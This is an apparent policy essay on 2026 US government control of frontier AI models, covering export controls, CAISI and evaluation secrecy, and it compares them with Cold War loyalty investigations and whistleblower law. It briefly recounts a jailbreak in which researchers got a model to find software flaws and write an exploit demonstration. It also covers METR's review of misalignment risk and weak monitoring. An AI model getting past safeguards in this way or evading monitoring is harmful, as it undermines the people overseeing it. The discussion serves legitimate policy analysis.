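Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agencies must work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Tillipman notes that they must also, where the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This left the NSA judging which models need special handling while it was part of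 a security establishment under orders to acquire them.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

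At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order could apply inside the country because American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in California as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

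According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the government had supplied its evidence only verbally. The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

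Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, so others with the Amazon report could check the result.

Officials gave a different account. One told FOX Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another said that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). If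 the government's security was the real reason, Anthropic could not have ended the lockdown just by improving its safeguards.

#### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over some of Mythos 5's intended users.

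Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the original safeguards, its findings do little to support the decision to take the model offline.

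Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this extended work the company was already doing. But two of its products were under government restrictions at the time, so it is hard to call the promises entirely voluntary.

Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any intention to require approval.

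### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited its next launch without an export order. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. The Trump administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to reporting quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

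OpenAI could have refused, but its rival Anthropic had refused to pause a launch and lost two models within days. The request therefore carried a threat, even if nobody stated it. OpenAI waited 12 days, compared with 18 days of controls on Anthropic, and there was no government order for a court to review.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, but did not disclose its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Reporters have since learned that companies can submit closed models, which run on the developer's own systems, for review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models, which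 anyone can download, once their developers have released them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

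### What changed in the autumn

On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That day the administration also announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

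In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's job is to carry out the accord, which six developers have joined. Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were following the accord.

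Officials were also planning to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). In November, two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

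| Body | Authority gained in 2026 | Limits and losses |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models count as covered | It must consult other officials, and the June order gives it no power to block a launch |
| Treasury | Helped design the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; has a seat on the Super Intelligence Force | The order gives it no power to block a launch |
| Pentagon | Acts through the NSA, which is part of it | The June order does not include the May plan for it to lead testing for civilian governments |
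| Commerce secretary | Imposed and lifted controls on two models | White House officials have taken a growing part in running CAISI |
| Director of national intelligence | Coordinates AI policy across the government | The role rests on the president's decision |
| CAISI | Testing agreements with three more developers | Lost its public reporting and its lead in deciding which models matter |

The Commerce Secretary used export law to take control over model releases, while the department's testing office, CAISI, lost its ability to speak publicly. The June order gives CAISI no direct role, and its parent institute, NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult.

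### CAISI and the five conditions of survival

CAISI still exists, but only because the executive branch wants it to. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish it in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

Access is its strongest point. It has agreements with five leading developers, and it tested Fable 5's safeguards during the June dispute. This access still depends on the developers' consent, though they may hesitate to withdraw it after that dispute.

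CAISI is short of staff and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff. Its leaders have also had no protection. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

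CAISI's audience has shrunk most of all. In the week after Trump signed the June order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Until then, Gizmodo noted, the office had shared information about models' capabilities with the public. Testing continued, and in August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped.

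Some people argue that moving closer to the White House would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, and that its findings would reach officials who can act on them. But those officials don't have to respond to the findings, and nobody outside would know if they ignored them. CAISI has kept its formal existence and its access but lost most of its independence, and no official had to declare an emergency for this to happen.

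### Two readings of the same events

Defenders of the government's actions can point first to what the models could do. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less sure how much Mythos had improved in practice at finding them. The NSA also knows more about foreign hackers than a small standards office does. Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous release, so officials used the fastest compulsory tool they had. They withdrew it within three weeks.

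Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a modest, settled process the government would overreact to the first serious cyber threat. The alarm over Fable 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order and seven weeks before the framework was due. On this reading, officials improvised because the process was not ready.

Some of the secrecy is also reasonable. Tillipman, who thinks the decisive role should have stayed with CAISI, accepts that companies would quickly learn to game published test questions. The Center for American Progress condemns the whole system but concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

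Critics reply that the executive now decides, without a statute written for the purpose or any published rules, who may release a frontier model. The executive order states that it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Tillipman adds that the government can turn a "voluntary" test into a requirement by giving preference in contract awards to companies that take it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's campaign committee early access to a powerful model, or holding back a company's model while approving its competitor's.

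Export controls rest on a 2018 law, so the claim that there was no statute needs some qualification. But Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, not to decide what Americans may use. The law also exempts export decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, so "unreviewable" is a slight exaggeration.

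Officials restrained the GPT-5.6 launch in much the same way, though they were on better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. This is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that they only wanted to punish Anthropic. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, they also left several models on the market that could do what the Amazon report had described as alarming.

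The argument from necessity explains what happened in June better than what happened in the months that followed. A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long a review can last, what makes a partner trusted and how a company can appeal. Publishing those details would not help a hacker. The White House had published none of them ten weeks after finishing the framework.

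### Evaluators who depend on a company's consent

The June order concentrates on hacking, so a model that hid its mistakes from its users or pursued goals its developer never intended could fall below the NSA's threshold. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in federal policy from safety, including whether models act on human values, to security against outside threats. Private evaluators therefore do much of the published work on such safety questions.

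These evaluators had little influence in June. Private organizations, the British and American governments and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government then acted on a report from Amazon, which partners with Anthropic and also develops competing models. No public process required officials to weigh that report against the earlier tests.

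A private evaluator such as METR can review a company's safety claims when the company cooperates. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

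METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that the public version leaves out, and these led it to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could at least tell the public whether the missing examples were reassuring or worrying. A confidentiality agreement can allow that, and an evaluator who finds the terms too strict can refuse to sign or end the review. If the government classified the examples, even METR staff with clearances could face prosecution for describing them. Officials might decide, perhaps correctly, that even a sentence such as "the monitoring is weaker than it looks" would reveal a weakness to an enemy.

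METR could still test publicly available models, compare a developer's new claims with its old ones, and announce that it could no longer review the other models. Its October conclusion would be a poor substitute for a new review, because it depended mainly on what the models Anthropic had in July could not do. Each new model can do more, and a government would be most likely to classify the most capable models.

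## Loyalty investigations of scientists and advisers

Anyone who evaluates a classified model needs a security clearance, which the government grants and can revoke. It may revoke a clearance after a loyalty investigation, in which it examines a person's associations, opinions or character to decide whether it can trust them.

A defense ministry might dismiss an AI evaluator for her conduct, such as leaving test results on a train, or for her competence, such as misreading those results. It is judging her loyalty if it dismisses her because she once signed a petition against autonomous weapons or worked for a company the president dislikes. A reviewer can establish whether she left the results on the train, but a finding of disloyalty is mostly a prediction, which she can't disprove in advance.

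Loyalty investigations weaken oversight by removing people who know enough to object, and a secret program may have only a few dozen such people outside its own management. The investigations also affect those who stay. If a committee of ten loses one member over his advice, the other nine may become less candid because they know their own advice could be used as evidence against them.

### The orders of 1947 and 1953

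The Moynihan Commission's *Loyalty*, part of an official inquiry into government secrecy, dates the American practice of judging loyalty from confidential files to the First World War. The Civil Service Commission was still barring applicants on loyalty grounds in 1921, more than two years after the fighting ended.

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of everyone entering civilian employment in the executive branch, and a check of existing employees against FBI records. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) allowed dismissal on "reasonable grounds" for believing that a person was disloyal. Loyalty boards could consider membership in any group that the attorney general had listed as subversive, or "sympathetic association" with one.

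An accused employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing, but the FBI could withhold the names of its informants. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) points out that often even the board members did not know who had made the complaint. Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee who lost her job this way, could not question her accusers. An appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950, reasoning that a government job is a privilege, and the Supreme Court split evenly, which left that ruling in place.

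Employees could appeal to the head of their agency and then to a Loyalty Review Board outside it, though that board could only advise. Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (April 1951) lowered the standard for dismissal to "a reasonable doubt" about loyalty. The State Department had cleared the diplomat John Service in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949, but the Review Board reopened his case and found reasonable doubt under the new standard, and the department dismissed him. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own rules.

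In April 1953 President Eisenhower replaced the program with *Executive Order 10450*, which let an agency keep an employee only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The grounds for removal included heavy drinking, mental illness and "sexual perversion", which officials used against gay employees. Eisenhower also abolished the Loyalty Review Board, so only a court could review an agency's decisions from outside. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a food and drug inspector whom the government had dismissed over his associations, and limited the summary dismissal procedure to jobs that affected national security.

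### How many people lost their jobs

| Period | Dismissed | Resigned | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1947 to April 1951 | 308 | 3,103 | Loyalty cases |
| May to December 1953 | 1,086, of whom 33 had a hearing | 1,400 | All "security" grounds, including drinking and crime |
| 1947 to 1956 | About 2,700 | About 12,000 | A historian's estimate, from more than 5 million people screened |

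The earliest figures come from *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (The Press, 1951). The figures for 1953 come from a Civil Service Commission report that Lay sent to the National Security Council in *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (1954). *Truman's Loyalty Program* (Truman Library) quotes the estimate for the whole period.

None of these numbers measures disloyalty. Some people resigned because they had something to hide, some to avoid a humiliating hearing, and some because they had found a better job. An early count in *Time* included 44 people whom investigators had confused with someone of the same name.

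The Eisenhower figures are less reliable because both parties wanted to use them. Republican leaders spoke of "security risks" as if the phrase meant Communists. When reporters asked for details, the State Department counted 590 security dismissals, 11 of them for subversion, while the Civil Service Commission counted 117 for the same department, 43 for subversion. According to Rackow, an Air Force security officer offered to bet that up to 95 percent of his service's cases were ordinary findings of unsuitability. A later official total of 8,008 "security risks" included 5,912 people whose cases had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

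### Oppenheimer's advice as evidence

After directing Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists that Congress had created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb.

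The eight members who met that October all advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Nobody knew how to make the existing design work, and the effort would divert reactors from making plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected that the weapon's power had no natural limit, so its main use would be to kill civilians. Six members thought the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

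In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue. The committee was right that the 1949 design would fail, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and Oppenheimer then dropped his technical objections.

#### The 1954 hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, whom General Groves had disregarded in 1943. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

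A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case over four weeks in April and May 1954. The members had studied the FBI's file beforehand with the AEC's lawyer. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during secret testimony. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and reporting his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss.

The best evidence against Oppenheimer was his conduct after a friend mentioned, in 1943, a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer turned him down but later gave Army security officers a false account of the approach, and he admitted at the hearing that he had lied. A government could reasonably refuse secrets to someone who had done that, although the AEC had known about the lie when it cleared him in 1947.

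The board voted 2–1 against restoring Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found that he was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners upheld the decision 4–1, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented.

The commissioners' main opinion relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and disclaimed reliance on his advice about the bomb. This differed from the board's reasoning, but it probably did little to reassure other advisers. The AEC had listed the advice among the charges and published the transcript, in which its lawyer questioned Oppenheimer about that advice at length.

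In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the AEC's decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance because the agency had violated its own procedures. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have kept his clearance.

#### The committee afterward

The General Advisory Committee kept its statutory basis, its clearances and its meetings after the Oppenheimer hearing, but its influence had begun to fall earlier, when Truman rejected its advice and Oppenheimer's term ended in 1952. Strauss preferred advisers such as Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer.

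Scientists regained the president's attention after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House, as Rabi had urged, and it helped persuade him to pursue a ban on nuclear tests. Independent scientific advice therefore survived the hearing, but the hearing removed the best-known critic of the weapons program during several years when the United States was rapidly expanding its arsenal.

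### Condon and Fort Monmouth

Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos after a month, lost his clearance even though officials had repeatedly cleared him. He was running the National Bureau of Standards in March 1948 when a House subcommittee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The Commerce Department's loyalty board had just cleared him, and the AEC cleared him that July. Truman refused to give Congress the files and appeared beside Condon in public.

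Condon left the Bureau for Corning Glass in 1951. Two years later, his successor, Allen Astin, had to fight for his job over a battery additive. A review board cleared Condon again for military work in July 1954, but the Navy secretary suspended the clearance in October, and Condon gave up and left the company. Unlike a criminal acquittal, a loyalty clearance is not final, because a board can reopen the case whenever the standard or the political mood changes.

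In 1953, the Army suspended about forty civilian employees of its Signal Corps radar and communications laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. Senator Joseph McCarthy was holding hearings on a supposed spy ring there, using the subcommittee that had grown out of Truman's wartime investigation. He exposed no spies, and the Army eventually reinstated nearly everyone, some only after they went to court. In the meantime, the laboratories had to do without experienced engineers.

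### Germany in 1933 and the Soviet Union in 1948

Germany's civil-service law of 7 April 1933 let the Nazi government dismiss officials who were of "non-Aryan" descent or whose past politics suggested they would not reliably support the new state. Professors were civil servants, and the economist Fabian Waldinger found that about 18 percent of mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. James Franck, who later led the Chicago scientists' report on the atomic bomb, was exempt as a war veteran but resigned in protest. Forty-two of his colleagues at Göttingen signed a statement condemning him, and few German scientists protested publicly.

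The Soviet state also decided which theory was true. At a meeting in August 1948, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three geneticists who had defended their field publicly recanted the same day. By a common estimate, about 3,000 biologists lost their posts. The country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had died in prison in 1943.

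Unlike the German and Soviet governments, the American government did not tell physicists what to conclude about physics or dismiss people by ancestry. Dismissed Americans could sue, and some won. They could also publish their case and find private work, although blacklists made work harder to find. Oppenheimer continued to run a research institute in Princeton. The German and Soviet cases show that a government can silence most of a profession with little effort when its members have no courts, newspapers or other employers to turn to.

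Soviet physicists suffered less than biologists, although the police had jailed Lev Landau for a year in 1938. In early 1949 officials planned a conference to attack relativity and quantum theory, then canceled it. According to a story that the historian David Holloway records, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, warned that the bomb depended on both theories, and Stalin agreed to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them later. The story may be embellished, but the leadership had a clear reason to protect physics. If the physics was false, the bomb would fail on a known date in front of them, whereas officials could blame a bad harvest on weather or sabotage.

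That protection covered the physicists' scientific knowledge but not their opinions of the project. Pyotr Kapitsa lost his institute in 1946 after complaining about how the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, was running the bomb program.

### Did the programs catch spies?

The case for loyalty investigations starts with Klaus Fuchs, who spied at Los Alamos. He was a Communist, as were many of the Americans who spied for Moscow in the 1940s, so political associations were relevant evidence. The government also could not wait for proof of a crime, because it could not recover a secret once a spy had passed it on.

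Because spies are rare, a loyalty investigation can flag far more innocent people than spies. In a hypothetical example, a government screens 2 million employees, of whom 100 are spies. Its investigation flags 80 percent of the spies and 0.5 percent of everyone else. That is 80 spies and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged are spies. At a weapons laboratory with 2,000 staff, of whom 10 are spies, the same investigation would flag 8 spies and about 10 innocent people. An investigation that makes sense in the laboratory can therefore be indefensible across a whole government, which supports the line the Supreme Court drew in 1956.

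The investigations were poor at identifying spies. In 1950 Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, testified that the program had not found a single case of espionage. Codebreakers found Fuchs by reading Soviet cables, and the American programs did not cover him anyway because he was a British scientist. The Army had dismissed two spies, Joel Barr in 1942 and Julius Rosenberg in 1945, from the Signal Corps because of their Communist ties. It did not realize they were spies, and both found jobs with defense contractors.

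Defenders can fairly reply that the programs may have deterred spying or pushed spies to resign quietly. Moscow had also shut down many of its American networks after a courier defected in 1945, leaving fewer spies to catch. Nobody can measure the deterrent effect. But the programs targeted ideology, and later spies such as Aldrich Ames mostly wanted money. Investigators who examined conduct could have asked how Ames had paid cash for a half-million-dollar house.

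The investigations were cheap. The Civil Service Commission charged about $5 for a routine check and $230 for a full investigation, and at those prices its work in the last seven months of 1953 cost a little over $2 million. The greater harm was to the people who lost careers, the laboratories that lost staff, and anyone who needed frank advice.

### Silence among scientists

*The Academic Mind* (1958), by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens, is the best survey of the period. It drew on interviews with 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges in 1955 and classed nearly half as at least moderately apprehensive about attacks on their politics. The professors who were most tolerant of dissent tended to worry most. By comparison, in a 1954 survey by Samuel Stouffer, 13 percent of the general public felt less free to speak their minds than before, though he asked a different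 question.

The evidence for government staff is more limited. The psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed federal employees for a 1952 study and found that many avoided organizations, publications and conversations that might attract an investigator. They chose a small group and could not compare its members' behavior with what it had been before 1947.

These studies are better evidence that scientists were afraid and cautious than that they kept quiet about weapons. None includes a count of the warnings that government scientists decided not to write, which would be almost impossible to produce. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos did sign a protest over the Oppenheimer decision, though protesting as a group was easier than objecting alone in a classified memo.

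### Clearances and AI officials in 2025 and 2026

On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of offenses that included politicizing and leaking intelligence, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). One was Vinh Nguyen, who led the National Security Agency's work on AI. The agency's acting director, William Hartman, tried unsuccessfully to protect him (WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025)). Barnes and Haberman reported in The New York Times that Nguyen was one of at least three serving officials with nonpartisan reputations who lost both their clearances and their jobs.

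A director who had evidence that someone leaked secrets would be right to act, but the public memo made general accusations against 37 people as a group. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) asked Gabbard what evidence she had against each person, whether she had followed the established procedures, and whether anyone could appeal. They also noted that at least two of the 37 worked for Congress, so the executive had taken access away from people who might have helped oversee it.

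Other removals are harder to classify. In April 2025 Trump fired the NSA's director, Timothy Haugh, and his deputy without a public explanation. Laura Loomer, an activist who had just met the president, claimed they had been disloyal but offered no evidence, according to Michigan Public (2025). The same month, Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had vouched for the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of others at the security company where he worked because of their association with him.

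The case closest to AI evaluation is that of Collin Burns, who was director of CAISI for only days in April 2026. Internetua later recounted that anonymous sources had told The Washington Post that officials pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration. The Pentagon had also cited trust as one reason for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The sources' account is not evidence about Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who resigned in July without giving a reason (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

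A former Anthropic employee who judges models made by Anthropic or its rivals may have a conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to keep him out of those decisions and make him sell any shares. Barring former employees of AI companies from the office altogether would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned to do it at one of the few companies that build them.

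## Whistleblower channels when the work is secret

A whistleblower channel is a lawful way to report wrongdoing or danger, with protection against retaliation. When an AI model is classified, an engineer with a clearance may be the only person outside management who knows that it failed a test. Secrecy leaves that engineer fewer lawful ways to report the failure, because describing it to someone who isn't authorized to know may be a crime, even if the description is accurate.

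### Four ways to object

A protected disclosure is a report for which a statute shields the worker from retaliation, provided it concerns a listed kind of wrongdoing and goes to a listed recipient. Internal dissent is disagreement that a worker expresses to colleagues or superiors, as the Chicago scientists did in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition. A leak passes restricted information to someone who has no right to it. In a public protest, a worker openly states an opinion without revealing restricted information.

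| Act | What a US worker must do to stay lawful when the information is classified | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Report a listed kind of wrongdoing to a listed recipient who may see the information, by secure means | A legal ban on retaliation, of varying strength |
| Internal dissent | Speak only to people with the right clearance and a need to know | Some, if the dissent also reports wrongdoing; little for a disagreement about policy |
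| Leak | Nothing makes it lawful | None; the Espionage Act has no public-interest defense |
| Public protest | Leave out classified facts, and submit the text for government review first if a secrecy agreement requires it | Free-speech rights against the government, but few against a private employer |

Classification matters most when a whistleblower leaks information. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The government fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblower law could protect him, because no statute had forbidden the disclosure. The law could not have protected him if the plan had been classified.

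Public protest is safer and sometimes works. Senators were negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026 largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears of uncontrolled AI, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But if a protester is worried by a classified test she can't cite, the public has to take her word for it.

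### The route for intelligence workers

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term includes a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. It excludes differences of opinion about policy, so Szilard's objection to bombing Japan without warning would probably not have qualified.

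A worker reports to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The inspector general then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the worker may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on how to do so securely. Either way, the head of the agency under suspicion handles the complaint.

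In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees after Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees received it in late September, after a public dispute. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*.

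That change did not end disputes over handling. Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit law group, represents an intelligence employee who complained in April 2025 that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons. The employee also alleged that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The allegations may be wrong, but in February 2026, nine months after the client completed the filing, Whistleblower Aid was still writing to the committees about what had happened to the filing.

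The 1998 act contained no remedy for retaliation. President Obama added one in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids agencies to fire workers or revoke their clearances for making protected disclosures. An agency's own inspector general reviews a retaliation claim first. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the worker can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review. The outside reviewers can only recommend a remedy to the agency head. Congress later put much of the directive into law and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018, but it did not give workers a right to sue. Courts have largely refused to second-guess clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), so a manager who wants to remove a whistleblower has a reason to try revoking the whistleblower's clearance first.

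### Contractors and the intelligence exclusion

Employees of ordinary defense contractors have better protection. They may report gross mismanagement, violations of law or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, a member of Congress, GAO, a contracting official or a responsible company manager. They can sue if the government does not remedy retaliation within about seven months. But the law excludes disclosures that relate to an intelligence agency's activities or arise from work for one, so an engineer's right to sue may depend on whether her company's customer is the Army or the NSA.

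On 21 May 2026, the Senate passed S. 4631, which would remove that exclusion. The bill would also bar federal officials from asking a contractor to retaliate, and bar companies from using employment agreements to waive these rights (bill text, Congressional Record). The House passed its own version on 20 July (House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that the House version leaves out intelligence contractors.

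The House took up an amended version of S. 4631 on 30 November (Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026)). It postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If the House changes the text, the Senate must approve the bill again before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

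The executive branch has made it harder for contractors to answer Congress. An executive order of 20 November 2026 requires them to tell the White House when Congress requests information and to follow its instructions on what to withhold (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. The White House argues that it cannot share sensitive information with contractors who might pass it on. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman considers the order unconstitutional, and points out that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing a contract because it complied with a congressional request. An AI developer with government contracts would face this risk if Congress asked it for test results. In September the administration was also considering much wider use of nondisclosure agreements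 for federal staff (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

### Thomas Drake and the surveillance programs

Thomas Drake started work as a senior NSA official on 11 September 2001. He came to believe that the agency had rejected ThinThread, a cheap data-analysis system with strong privacy protections, and was wasting money on Trailblazer, a more expensive system with weaker protections that contractors were building. In September 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional aide took the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general, and Drake became one of the investigators' main sources. The inspector general's classified report of December 2004 supported much of the complaint. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, though its cost and delays might have ended it anyway.

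Drake then gave a Baltimore Sun reporter information that he maintains was unclassified. FBI agents searched his home in November 2007 while looking for the source of a different story, about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them for keeping classified documents. They dropped all ten in June 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and criticized the government for taking so long to charge him. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had exposed Drake's role and destroyed records that might have helped his defense.

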